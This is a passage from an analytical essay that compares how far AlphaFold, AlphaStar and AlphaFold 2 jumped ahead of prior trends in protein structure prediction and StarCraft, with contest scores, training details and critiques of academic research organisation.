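Several other groups came close to the 70 percent precision in contact prediction, and the average of the six best groups on each target showed a similar, slightly smaller improvement in structures. Zhang's group still predicted contacts rather than distances, but it had a better folding program than Xu's. AlQuraishi suggests that without AlphaFold the field might have moved towards combining Xu's distances with Zhang's folding program, and that the full effect might not have appeared until the next contest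 in 2020. On that view, DeepMind brought the result forward by about two years.

In their overview of CASP13, Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that the new methods had essentially solved the problem of predicting the overall fold of single proteins with enough known relatives. AlQuraishi wrote at the same time that protein structure prediction was not solved. They counted a fold as correct from about 50 points, while he wanted an average of about 85. He estimated that predictors did very well on perhaps 30 percent of proteins and reasonably well on another 20 percent. Both agreed that the models were not accurate enough for designing drugs.

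### One or two contests ahead

AlQuraishi compared AlphaFold's gain with the recent rate of progress between contests. He defined the expected improvement as the average rise per round in the winner's free-modelling score between CASP10 and CASP12. Zhang's group improved on the previous best by almost exactly that amount, and AlphaFold by about 1.8 times as much, or "two CASPs in one".

Rounds are two years apart, so 1.8 rounds equal 3.6 years of progress. Subtracting the two years that had passed leaves a jump of 1.6 years. Other baselines give very different results:

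| Period that sets the earlier pace | Gain of 1.8 rounds, in years | After subtracting two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | About 2 | About 0 |
| 2012–2016 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 2002–2016, with no progress before 2012 | 12.6 | 10.6 |

The first row is based on AlQuraishi's remark that the improvement from CASP11 to CASP12 was about as large in absolute terms as AlphaFold's. The earlier improvement made few if any headlines, although he thinks it was arguably harder because it started from a lower level. The last row averages the progress of 2012 to 2016 over the flat decade as well, and AlphaFold passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold only against this baseline.

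For protein structure prediction, the recent pace of progress is a better guide than the earlier plateau, because AlphaFold relied on the methods that had ended the plateau, co-evolution and deep networks, and both were still improving when DeepMind joined. In Go, by contrast, public results had been almost flat for more than three years when AlphaGo appeared.

AlQuraishi advised readers to take his unit with a "mountainful of salt", since it rests on only three contests. Target difficulty can also change from one contest to the next. GDT_TS measures the overall fold, so a high score can hide errors in the small region where a protein binds another molecule. On the stricter GDT_HA score, AlphaFold was much further from a solution.

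He also doubted that the pace would last, because a new team with excellent engineers might bring a large gain when it arrives, but "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once". If the faster trend did continue, he expected the average score to reach about 85 points in four or five years, but AlphaFold 2 reached that level on difficult targets in two years.

### Criticism of universities and drug companies

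AlQuraishi calls the result an indictment of academic science. By his estimate, dozens of academic groups were working on protein structure, with a total of perhaps one or two hundred researchers or slightly more. DeepMind had about ten, most of them specialists in machine learning. He gives two main reasons for its success:

- Academic groups kept their discoveries secret until each CASP was over, so they learned from one another only once every two years. Xu and Zhang each had part of what was needed to rival AlphaFold, but they worked separately. DeepMind's team could share its results all the time.
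- University laboratories had almost no well-paid software engineers. DeepMind could train very large networks and quickly test and discard ideas, and AlQuraishi doubts that it would have found its simple final method otherwise.

He is even harsher about drug companies. They had hundreds of thousands of employees and a direct interest in protein structures, and some had private collections of structures that rivalled the public archive for certain protein families. Yet they spent almost nothing on improving prediction methods. He compares this to technology companies ignoring image recognition until a drug company entered and won the main contest. He left this criticism out of the peer-reviewed version.

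Comparing ten people with hundreds is somewhat unfair to the universities. CASP13 had six prediction categories, so many of the 98 groups were working on other parts of the problem, such as how proteins fit together. DeepMind also started from methods that academic groups had spent a decade developing. More researchers might not have ended the plateau sooner, because contact prediction needed more sequence data as well as better statistics.

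His point about engineering is stronger. He attributes about half of AlphaFold's improvement to a few simple ideas and half to the design of its network. Other groups could copy the ideas quickly, but most had nobody who could build and train a network of that quality. Protein structure prediction was therefore neglected in a different sense from Go, which very few people worked on. It lacked engineers, regular exchange between groups and investment from the companies that stood to gain most. Its methods were only partly neglected, since Xu had brought deep residual networks into the field before DeepMind entered CASP.

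### The five facts for proteins, as of 2018

1. Free-modelling scores hardly rose in the ten years before 2012. The precision of contact prediction then went from about 20 percent to 27 percent in 2014 and 47 percent in 2016.
2. CASP12 had 96 research groups. AlQuraishi puts the number of academic researchers in the field in the low hundreds and calls their combined computing resources "not insignificant", without giving a figure.
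3. DeepMind had about ten researchers on the project. AlQuraishi thinks that its computing power helped it to test ideas quickly, but he does not estimate how much it used, so a comparison with the universities is possible only for people.
4. Co-evolution and deep networks for contact prediction were in print by 2017. Xu published distance prediction shortly before the CASP13 results. Potentials specific to one protein were also known. The learned reference and the direct use of gradient descent on the predicted distances were DeepMind's main additions.
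5. The best free-modelling models gained 12.8 points on average between 2016 and 2018, with all groups counted. AlphaFold was about 1.6 years ahead of the trend since 2012, level with the pace of 2014 to 2016, and more than ten years ahead only if the baseline includes the plateau. AlQuraishi's even split between ideas and engineering is the only available estimate of how much of this gain came from DeepMind's resources.

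## StarCraft, 2010–2019

Hobbyists and students had been writing programs, or bots, for the original StarCraft since about 2010, but none had come close to beating a professional. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players in December 2018. Programmers had been able to connect learning programs to StarCraft II for only 16 months, so there was no long record of results to compare with AlphaStar's, as there was for AlphaFold after 24 years of CASP.

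In both games, each player controls one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), gathers minerals and gas, and spends them on buildings and an army. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings.

### Why StarCraft was hard

As in poker, StarCraft players can't see everything that matters. They see only the parts of the map near their own units and have to send scouts to find out what the opponent is building. Players act at the same time instead of taking turns. An early choice of building may decide a battle ten minutes later. In *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues count about 36,000 moments in a 25-minute game at which a player could act, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess.

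By one estimate, a player with 50 to 200 units, each with about ten possible actions, has between 10^50 and 10^200 combinations to choose from at any moment. DeepMind's figures are much lower: 10^8 for a single mouse-and-keyboard command and 10^26 for the form of action AlphaStar used. The number depends on how much a program can order at once, but even 10^8 is far too many for the kind of tree search that worked in Go.

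StarCraft has no single best strategy. A fast attack may beat investment in the economy, which may beat strong defences, which may beat the fast attack. A program that learns only from its latest opponent can cycle through these strategies without improving.

### Bots by students and hobbyists

BWAPI, a programming interface from 2009, let bots play the original game directly. The AIIDE conference on AI in games held its first yearly bot contest in 2010, and two more contests, one of them a student tournament, followed in 2011. AIIDE had 17 entrants in 2010, 8 in 2013 and 21 in 2016 (Čertický and Churchill, 2017, *The Current State of StarCraft AI Competitions and Bots*). The student tournament attracted around 50 a year, and at first many of them came from one university course.

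Several bots used search or machine learning for parts of the game, but hand-written rules could still win contests. LetaBot won the 2016–17 student tournament with strategies that its author had written to beat particular opponents. In the last games of the final, it attacked with its workers, and the other bot could not counter the attack.

Human opponents were much harder to surprise. On iCCup, an online ladder, Ontañón and colleagues place the best bots at ranks D to D+, average amateurs at C+ to B, and professionals at A− to A+. The AIIDE organisers also arranged exhibition matches for Skynet, the winning bot of 2011 and 2012:

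- In 2011 it lost 2–0 to Oriol Vinyals, a former professional who was out of practice and who later became one of AlphaStar's two team leaders. Skynet's first attack almost won one game, but it then sent its soldiers forward one at a time.
- In 2012 it lost to Mike Lange, known as Bakuryu, one of the best Zerg players outside Korea. He ran a few small units around Skynet's base while half of its workers chased them in vain.

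Bots improved against one another. BTHAI, which hardly changed between the 2011 and 2012 CIG contests, won 57.5 percent of its qualifying games in the first and about 20 percent of its games in the second. If its opponents were typical, the field gained nearly 300 Elo points in a year. That estimate is probably too high, because two of BTHAI's four opponents in 2011 crashed often and so gave away games. But the gains didn't carry over to play against strong humans, and Čertický and Churchill still judged the bots to be at an amateur level in 2017.

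They hoped that better techniques and the new interest from companies would let bots compete with human experts "in the next few years". The AIIDE organisers were planning to support GPU computation but had not yet done so, so bots in the contest had had little opportunity to use the large neural networks that had transformed Go.

### The StarCraft II interface

In August 2017, DeepMind and Blizzard, the publisher of StarCraft II, released free tools for training programs to play the game, along with a large collection of human games. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, describe two ways for a program to play. The standard interface shows it a simplified screen and overview map and accepts commands much like a person's clicks. The raw interface lists every visible unit on the map and takes orders for each one separately. They write that using the raw interface counts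 as "cheating" in comparisons with humans, because it gives the program much more information.

The researchers trained their first agents, or game-playing programs, by standard reinforcement learning, using three network designs with 100 runs each and 600 million steps per run. None won a full game against the easiest of the ten built-in opponents. The most successful agent learned to lift its buildings into the air, out of the enemy's reach, and keep them there until the 30-minute limit produced a draw. Agents rewarded with the game's running score mostly left their workers mining and built nothing.

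Results on seven small practice tasks were mixed. In a short battle, the best network averaged 101 points, compared with 41 for a DeepMind game tester and 215 for a player at Grandmaster level, the top league. In a task that required planning several steps ahead to train soldiers, the best network averaged 6 points, while both humans averaged more than 130.

Imitating human players worked better than reinforcement learning. A network trained on 800,000 human games built armies in the full game, which the reinforcement learning agents had failed to do. Vinyals and colleagues therefore proposed starting with imitation and improving the result with reinforcement learning. AlphaStar later followed this plan, so its basic method was public in 2017, along with the tools and many of the human games.

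The failed agents are a poor baseline for measuring AlphaStar's jump. They were a first attempt with ordinary methods, and other groups improved on them within about a year. TStarBots, which Sun and colleagues presented in 2018, beat the game's built-in cheating opponents, although it chose among hand-designed high-level actions. Because the failed agents never won, they also give an earlier rate of zero, which makes any later jump infinite by comparison, as a plateau would. The older bots don't provide a rate either, because they played a different game and nobody regularly measured them against people.

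### How AlphaStar learned

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain how DeepMind trained the final version of AlphaStar in 2019. Its neural network keeps a memory of the game so far and builds each action from parts: what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before observing the game again. Each part depends on those already chosen, so the network can pick a different target when attacking than when placing a building.

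DeepMind first trained the network to predict players' actions in 971,000 games from roughly the top fifth of the ladder, then refined it on 16,000 games won by very strong players. This imitation alone produced agents that ranked above 84 percent of human players.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded agents for winning. The main difficulty was discovering new strategies. An agent that handles ground units well will usually lose when it first tries aircraft, because it can't use them properly yet, and training then discourages it from using them at all. Human games helped in three ways. Every agent started from the imitation network, was penalized when its choices moved too far from the network's, and in some games received extra reward for copying the opening of a randomly chosen human game.

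DeepMind trained 12 agents in a league to keep them from cycling through the same strategies. It regularly saved copies of the agents, which stayed in the league as opponents.

- Three main agents, one for each race, played against themselves and the saved copies. Their job was to beat everyone.
- Three main exploiters played against the main agents and looked for weaknesses. They then went back to the imitation network and started looking for new ones.
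- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that would beat the league as a whole.

An older method, fictitious self-play, avoids circles by choosing equally among all past opponents, but it wastes many games on those that the agent almost always beats. For a large share of games, the league instead picked each saved opponent with a probability proportional to

(1 − *x*)^*p*

where *x* is the agent's chance of winning and *p* controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose *p* is 2 and an agent beats three opponents in 90, 50 and 20 percent of games. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the hardest opponent gets 71 percent of these games and the easiest about 1 percent. When an exploiter found a trick that worked, the main agents therefore got plenty of practice against it.

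The league ended with almost 900 saved players. Some groups of three formed a circle, with each player beating the next in at least 70 percent of games. About 3 million of these circles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents, which suggests that the main agents had become much less dependent on a particular opponent.

The 12 agents each used 32 TPUs for 44 days, about 16,900 TPU-days in total. Each agent also needed roughly 4,200 processor cores to run 16,000 games at once. A trained agent could play on one consumer GPU.

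### Human games and exploiters

DeepMind tested the parts of this method with less training, on one map and only in Protoss-against-Protoss games. It started with main agents alone and added features one at a time. A point on the rating scale is worth somewhat less than an ordinary Elo point because the formula uses *e* instead of 10.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| No human games | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
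| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| With a penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| With rewards for copying human openings | 1,540 |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 |

The agent trained without human games was rated below the easiest built-in opponent, which had a rating of 418 and had defeated DeepMind's first agents in 2017. AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without human games, but the same approach failed in StarCraft, at least with this amount of training. Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 rating points until DeepMind also used human games to guide exploration.

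The exploiters added 284 points and made the league much harder to exploit. Ordinary self-play produced an agent almost as strong as the one produced by the mixed training for main agents (1,519 against 1,540), but it forgot more. On average, it won 46 percent of its games against the past version it did worst against, compared with 71 percent for the agent from mixed training.

During training, the part of AlphaStar's network that predicts the winner also received information about the opponent's hidden units. In a separate test, agents trained with this information won 82 percent of their games against a fixed set of opponents, compared with 22 percent for those trained without it. AlphaStar did not need the information when it played, because it used the predictions only for learning.

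### The matches against TLO and MaNa

The first public results came from an earlier version. On 24 January 2019, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced two 5–0 wins from the previous month, against Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map. The Next Web's *How DeepMind’s AI defeated top players at StarCraft II* (2019) called both players high-ranking professionals, but TLO normally played Zerg. MaNa was a stronger test, since DeepMind counted him among the ten best Protoss players.

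AlphaStar would have been fairly unlikely to win five games in a row against MaNa if its chance of winning each game had been below 55 percent, but the five wins do not prove that it was far stronger. DeepMind also used a different agent from the league in each game, so a player had little chance to learn an agent's habits.

The larger dispute was about what AlphaStar could see and how fast it could act. It used the raw interface, so it saw the details of every visible unit at once, while the professionals had to move their view around the map. DeepMind replied that AlphaStar shifted its attention about 30 times a minute, about as often as the two professionals, and reacted after 350 milliseconds on average. It averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicks or the raw interface.

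Average action rates can hide bursts of speed that no person could match. An agent that makes 1,200 useful actions a minute during a five-second battle, and 200 a minute for the rest of a five-minute game, averages only 217. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions had sometimes been faster than those of both players, and that TLO's keyboard settings had inflated his average.

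DeepMind had also trained a version that had to move a camera, and internally rated it almost equal to the other version. MaNa beat a prototype of the camera version in a live game. This is weak evidence because it was only one game and the prototype had trained for only seven days, but the camera also made a difference in DeepMind's later tests. Agents trained only by imitation beat the built-in Elite opponent in 96 percent of games without the camera and 87 percent with it. The matches showed that AlphaStar could beat a top professional with these advantages, but not that it would have won without them.

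### The ladder games

DeepMind then tightened the limits with advice from professionals and Blizzard, and entered AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official server, under anonymous accounts.

| | Matches in December 2018 | Final ladder test in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss only | All three |
| Maps | 1 | 4 |
| View | Details of all visible units | Camera |
| Speed | Looser limit | At most 22 different actions in five seconds |
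| Training per agent | 16 TPUs for 14 days | 32 TPUs for 44 days |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Ladder players who had agreed to take part |
| Games | 10 | 30 with each race |
| Result | 10 wins | Grandmaster rank |

DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active players and had reached Grandmaster level with all three races. Its final ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. Before the final test, DeepMind had entered the imitation agents for 30 games per race and a half-trained version for 60 games per race.

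These conditions were much closer to those of a human player. AlphaStar averaged 200 to 259 actions a minute, depending on the race, while its opponents averaged 234 to 317 and reached much higher peaks. AlphaStar could still select units anywhere on the map and target places outside its camera view more precisely than a person can. TLO wrote that AlphaStar now felt very fair and very different from the January version, though by then he was advising the team and was a co-author of its paper.

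AlphaStar was better than 99.8 percent of about 90,000 players on the European server, which left around 180 above it. Vinyals and colleagues calculated TLO's rating as 6,334, slightly higher than AlphaStar's best. By Blizzard's rating formula, AlphaStar would win about 46 percent of its games against a player at that level. AlphaStar's ratings were based on 30 games per race, so luck could easily have shifted them by 250 points in either direction, and AlphaStar may have been somewhat stronger or weaker than TLO.

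The ladder games also did not test whether people could learn to beat AlphaStar. Skynet's opponents had won by finding a mistake and making it repeat that mistake, but AlphaStar's ladder opponents did not know whom they were playing. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not directly measure how well AlphaStar would withstand repeated play. DeepMind would have needed a long match against the best players, under the tighter limits, to claim that AlphaStar could beat them. The closest test was the single camera game, which MaNa won.

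In April 2019, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat the world champions, team OG, 2–0 at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). OpenAI had trained it by self-play for ten months with about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than half of what OpenAI's estimate implies for AlphaGo Zero. They played a simplified version of the game, in which players could choose from 17 of the 117 characters. Hand-written rules handled some of the program's tasks, such as the order in which to buy items, and the program saw everything visible to its team at once, without moving a camera. It then played 7,257 games of this restricted version against the public, including many people looking for weaknesses. It won 99.4 percent, or 99.0 percent without the games that its opponents abandoned, and 29 teams beat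 it at least once. The learning methods already existed, and Berner and colleagues call scaling them up the key ingredient.

### The five facts for StarCraft

1. StarCraft II had no useful earlier trend. DeepMind's agents of 2017 won no full games. In the original StarCraft, bots were still at an amateur level after seven years of contests.
2. Before DeepMind, individuals, students and small research groups wrote most of the bots. The AIIDE contest had 21 entrants in 2016 and did not yet support GPUs.
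3. The final AlphaStar paper has 42 authors. Training took about 16,900 TPU-days and some 50,000 processor cores, whereas play needed one GPU.
4. Imitation, reinforcement learning and self-play against past versions were all in print, and anyone could download the interface and the human games. The league with its exploiters was new, as were some of the learning rules.
5. In about two years, DeepMind went from agents that could not beat the easiest built-in opponent to one above 99.8 percent of ranked players. Nobody can convert this into years of earlier progress or adjust it for effort. Imitation alone brought AlphaStar to an average rating of 3,699, and reinforcement learning in the league raised it to 6,053.

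## AlphaFold 2 at CASP14, 2020

After CASP13, AlQuraishi expected the field to need about two more contests, even at the faster pace, to reach an average of 85 points. As he recalls in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he did not expect most predictions to score above 90 until the late 2020s. DeepMind reached that level at the next contest with AlphaFold 2, an entirely redesigned program.

### The results of CASP14

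Research groups made their predictions between May and July 2020, and the organisers announced the results on 30 November. AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS score was 92.4 on all targets and 87 on free-modelling targets, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021). The first AlphaFold had scored 68.5 and 58.9 two years earlier.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues report figures consistent with these medians in their overview of CASP14, though they give no medians themselves. Nearly all of the best models came from AlphaFold 2, and the trend line through the best models falls only from about 95 points for the easiest targets to about 85 for the hardest. About two thirds of the 96 targets had a model above 90, which they consider comparable to an experimental structure. Among free-modelling targets, about 30 percent passed 90 and 75 percent reached at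 least 80.

AlQuraishi counts 88 targets out of 97 on which AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction, while the overview reports only four on which another group scored higher. The two counts probably agree, because they add up to 92, the number of scored parts in DeepMind's account of the contest, *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021).

CASP ranks groups by z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a model's score is above the average for the same target. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports an average z-score of 2.65 for AlphaFold 2 and 1.00 for the runner-up, David Baker's group. The gap was much smaller at CASP13, where the first AlphaFold's total z-score for free modelling was 44 percent higher than the next group's, based on the figures in *Before and after AlphaFold2*.

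In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) measured the error in each protein's backbone after leaving out the worst-placed 5 percent of residues. The median error was 0.96 angstroms for AlphaFold 2 and 2.8 angstroms for the next best group. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 angstroms wide.

The assessors, who knew AlphaFold 2 only as group 427, found its predictions hard to believe. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* quotes one of them, Nick Grishin, as saying that the group was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". The targets were the hardest to date by the organisers' measure, according to the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a doctoral student's report on the conference. The group also could not have copied structures that nobody had yet solved, such as that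 of a membrane protein that Henning Tidow's laboratory had worked on for about two years. DeepMind's models enabled the laboratory to finish within hours.

Other groups also improved, continuing the academic trend, but AlphaFold 2 was far above that trend. Automatic servers, none of them DeepMind's, did about as well in 2020 as the best of all groups had done in 2018. AlQuraishi thought the runner-up's results were about what he had forecast for the field.

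### From an alignment to a structure

Unlike the first AlphaFold, which folded the protein in a separate calculation, AlphaFold 2's network produces the structure itself, so training can adjust every part of the network to reduce errors in the final coordinates. The program works in five steps:

1. It builds a multiple sequence alignment and looks for templates.
2. It sets up two tables of numbers. One has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. The other, the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of residues and holds information about how they relate to each other.
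3. A stack of 48 network blocks, called the Evoformer, repeatedly updates both tables.
4. The structure module turns the result into three-dimensional coordinates.
5. The program feeds its output back into the network and goes through steps 3 and 4 again, for four passes in total. DeepMind calls this recycling.

Earlier programs reduced the alignment to statistics on how strongly each pair of positions changes together. AlphaFold 2 keeps the individual sequences and processes them with attention, a method from machine translation in which the network learns how much each item should draw on every other item. The first AlphaFold and its rivals used image-recognition networks, which favour nearby positions. Bouatta and colleagues argue that this bias suits proteins poorly, because residues far apart along the chain often touch in the folded structure.

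The two tables exchange information in every block. If the alignment suggests that residues 12 and 80 touch, the Evoformer updates the entry for that pair. That entry then affects how much weight the network gives to different residues when it next processes the alignment. Older programs extracted the evidence for contacts once, whereas AlphaFold 2 can reinterpret the sequences as its estimate of the fold improves.

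The pair representation also has to describe something that can exist in three dimensions. The distances between any three residues must satisfy

|*d*(A,B) − *d*(B,C)| ≤ *d*(A,C) ≤ *d*(A,B) + *d*(B,C)

If residue A is 5 angstroms from residue B, and B is 6 from residue C, then A and C must be between 1 and 11 angstroms apart. A network that predicted each distance separately might give 20 for A and C, and no fold could match all three numbers. The Evoformer updates the entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C, for every possible B. In a protein of 200 residues, each pair belongs to 198 such triangles. These triangle updates give the network the information it needs to learn consistent distances, but do not force the distances to agree.

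The structure module treats each residue as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point and face the same way, and the module moves and turns them over several rounds. It does not keep the chain connected during these rounds, so it can correct one part without rearranging the rest. Later training discourages broken bonds, and a final adjustment repairs any that remain. If the whole protein is rotated, the module's output rotates with it, so the network doesn't have to learn the same shape in every orientation.

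During training, the program aligns the predicted structure with the real one at each residue in turn and measures how far the atoms are from their true positions. A prediction scores well only if its atoms are correctly placed relative to every residue. The network also learns to estimate its own error at each residue, and DeepMind used these estimates to choose among five predictions for each target.

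Recycling matters most for difficult proteins. DeepMind reconstructed the fold after each block in all four passes, giving 192 intermediate structures. For LmrP, a protein that carries substances across a cell membrane, the network found the structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a coronavirus protein with few known relatives, it kept rearranging the fold through almost its full depth. The final ORF8 model scored 87, while the models from Baker's and Zhang's groups got the protein's core wrong.

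### What the parts contributed

DeepMind changed or removed parts of the system to see how much accuracy depended on them.

| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| One kind of triangle update instead of two | Still high, but lower than with both |
| No recycling | Markedly lower |
| No training on the network's own predictions | Considerably lower |
| No BFD sequence database | 0.4 points lower |
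| No MGnify sequence database | 0.7 points lower |
| Neither BFD nor MGnify | 6.1 points lower |
| No averaging over repeated runs | Almost unchanged, and eight times faster |
| No final repair of bonds | Unchanged |

BFD and MGnify both include sequences from environmental samples such as soil, and they overlap, so removing one lowers accuracy only slightly. Removing both hardly changed the scores of most targets, but a few dropped by more than 20 points because they had almost no related sequences in the remaining databases. In a larger test, AlphaFold 2's accuracy fell sharply when alignments had fewer than about 30 sequences and improved little beyond about 100.

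Jumper and colleagues conclude that many mechanisms contributed to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. This would have made it harder to match than the first AlphaFold. AlQuraishi had attributed half of that earlier system's improvement to a few simple ideas.

Human judgement contributed very little. The team intervened on three difficult targets, which raised the average across the contest by 1.14 points. The network failed to fold parts of one target, a protein of 2,180 residues, because it had trained on much shorter pieces. DeepMind trained it further on longer pieces during the contest. With that version, the interventions would have added only 0.01 points.

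### Training data and hardware

AlphaFold 2 was trained on structures that the public Protein Data Bank had released by 30 April 2018. Its predecessor competed that year, so new training structures can explain little of the difference between the two systems' results.

DeepMind got more out of the known protein structures by training a first network on them and using it to predict structures for about 356,000 other sequences. It kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of the examples from them. The new network received only part of each protein and a reduced alignment, which made it hard to reproduce the first network's predictions without learning something general. Self-play could not have supplied this extra data, because there is no rule for checking whether a fold is correct, as there is in Go for determining who has won.

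Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's third-generation TPUs, or 1,400 core-days. That is a twelfth of what AlphaStar's training used, even if each core counts as a whole TPU. But that figure covers only one training run, and DeepMind trained five versions for the contest after an unknown number of experiments. The Oxford report estimates that repeating the final training would cost $25,000 to $200,000, and gives a rough guess of several million dollars for the whole project's computing.

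Baker's and Zhang's groups said they had trained their networks on about four GPUs for a couple of weeks. DeepMind equated its 128 cores with 100 to 200 GPUs, which is 25 to 50 times as many. The Oxford report gives a difference of roughly 100 times, which is too high by DeepMind's conversion.

### The size of the jump

How far AlphaFold 2 was ahead of the trend depends on whether the trend includes the first AlphaFold. Bouatta and colleagues put the best group's median on free-modelling targets at about 40 in 2016, 58.9 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. AlQuraishi estimated that the first AlphaFold made 1.8 contests' worth of progress at once. Dividing its gain of about 18.9 points by 1.8 gives a rough pace of 10.5 points per contest before 2016.

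| Period that sets the earlier pace | Points a year | Expected score in 2020 | AlphaFold 2's lead in points | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 5.3 | 61 | 26 | 5 |
| 2002–2016, with no progress before 2012 | 1.5 | 46 | 41 | 27 |
| 2012–2018, with the first AlphaFold | 6.7 | 72 | 15 | 2.2 |
| 2016–2018, with the first AlphaFold | 9.5 | 78 | 9 | 1 |

The two baselines that stop in 2016 count AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2 as a single jump, equal to five years of progress at the recent pace. For someone who expected the first AlphaFold's pace to continue, AlphaFold 2 was only one or two years early. The jump exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year threshold only when measured against the baseline that includes the long plateau.

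The five-year figure is probably too low. A pace of 10.5 points per contest implies a median of about 19 in 2012, which is no better than a random model. If the true median was 25, progress before 2016 was slower and the estimate rises to about 8.5 years.

Measuring progress in points also makes AlphaFold 2 look less surprising than it was. A model that places no residue within 1 angstrom of its true position cannot score more than 75, so the final gains, up to 87, required a precision that earlier gains did not. Even after seeing the first AlphaFold, AlQuraishi had expected this precision to take seven to nine years longer than it did, but he had not published that forecast and recalled it only after the result.

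The best estimate seems to be that AlphaFold 2 was five to nine years ahead of the pre-DeepMind trend, compared with 1.6 years for the first AlphaFold. Much of that gain came between 2018 and 2020, when rivals already knew how the first program worked.

### What DeepMind added to public work

AlphaFold 2 depended on decades of publicly funded research. The Protein Data Bank held about 170,000 structures by 2020, most from academic groups. Public projects had also built the main sequence databases and the software for searching them, and academic researchers had shown how to infer contacts between amino acids from evolutionary data. The Oxford report argues that taxpayers had spent several orders of magnitude more on this work than DeepMind could, though it gives no figures.

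These resources made the result possible, but they do not explain DeepMind's lead, because its rivals had them too. Several other teams at CASP14 even used BFD, the database built for AlphaFold.

Many of the machine-learning ideas were also public. Networks built mainly from attention appeared in 2017, and networks that handle three-dimensional rotations appeared in 2018. In 2019, AlQuraishi and a group around John Ingraham each published a program that predicted structure from sequence with a single network. Neither program could compete, because both used little or no evolutionary information. AlQuraishi's laboratory had also spent two years on three-dimensional networks of the kind DeepMind used, but the networks' computing requirements had slowed the work.

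DeepMind's own contributions included the triangle updates, the exchange of information between the alignment and pair representations in every block, and a structure module efficient enough for whole proteins. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that the first AlphaFold built directly on the CASP community's ideas, whereas in 2020 DeepMind very effectively implemented new ideas of its own.

AlphaFold 2 also had a larger team. DeepMind's account of the contest lists 19 equal contributors, about twice the size of the 2018 team. Its author list includes David Silver from the AlphaGo team and Oriol Vinyals from the AlphaStar team. During CASP14, one researcher at a time ran the predictions on a weekly rota, and an automatic test checked the whole system every day.

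AlQuraishi gives most of the credit to the particular people on the team, then to its organisation, and ranks both above DeepMind's money and machines. The team members were experienced professionals who could work for years on a shared goal, while university laboratories constantly lose students and reward individual achievement. The hardware still mattered, since an experiment that took an academic group a month might take DeepMind a few hours.

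The CASP organisers point out that the other participants together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but had divided them among competing groups. They blame this partly on research funding, especially in the United States. If they are right, the field had enough resources in 2020 but spread them too thinly, and more small groups would have done little to close the gap.

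AlQuraishi also thinks the problem suited DeepMind unusually well because it had a clear score, a large body of data, and difficulties that by then were mostly about machine learning. He writes that in much of biology the interesting work is deciding what the question should be, and that a large team focused on one target is less useful for that.

### Whether AlphaFold 2 solved protein folding

In November 2020 the CASP organisers declared that AlphaFold 2 had solved a 50-year-old problem. Their overview later limited the claim to single, ordered proteins, meaning those that settle into a stable shape. Three larger problems remained open:

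- **Complexes.** Most proteins work in combination with others. At CASP14, 39 groups predicted the structures of complexes and made only small progress since 2018. AlphaFold 2 predicted single chains, and three of its five scores below 70 were for parts of complexes. The lowest of these, about 50, was for a piece of a bacterial flagellum whose shape depends heavily on neighbouring pieces.
- **Moving proteins.** LmrP opens alternately to the inside and the outside of the cell, but AlphaFold 2's first five predictions were all nearly identical. The team had to select different templates to get the other shape, which turned out to be the one in the experiment.
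- **The folding process.** AlphaFold 2 predicts the finished structure but not the path by which a real chain reaches it. AlQuraishi thought that this might take five years or a hundred.

Some critics also objected that AlphaFold 2 used related sequences, which a folding protein does not need. Kryshtafovych and colleagues reply that its accuracy at CASP14 did not fall when alignments were small. The objection still had some merit, because accuracy dropped in DeepMind's larger test when alignments had fewer than 30 sequences, although many of those models remained accurate.

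At least one of AlphaFold 2's low scores resulted from errors in the experimental structure. Two of its five lowest scores were for proteins that experimenters had studied in solution by nuclear magnetic resonance. When researchers reanalysed the data for one of them, the corrected structure matched AlphaFold 2's model with a score of 89.

AlQuraishi defended the word "solution" by distinguishing science from engineering. Before AlphaFold 2, nobody knew whether accurate prediction was possible or how long it would take to achieve. Afterwards, he thought, specialists knew roughly what to do for complexes and other special cases, even if the work was hard. He did not call the folding process solved, and still considered it a scientific problem. The evidence available in 2020 justified the claim of a solution for the structures of most single proteins, but not for protein folding as a whole.

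### The five facts for proteins, as of 2020

1. The best group's median score on free-modelling targets rose from about 40 in 2016 to 58.9 in 2018. Other groups surpassed the 2018 level by 2020.
2. CASP14 had 97 research groups from 19 countries. Two of the strongest trained their networks on about four GPUs each.
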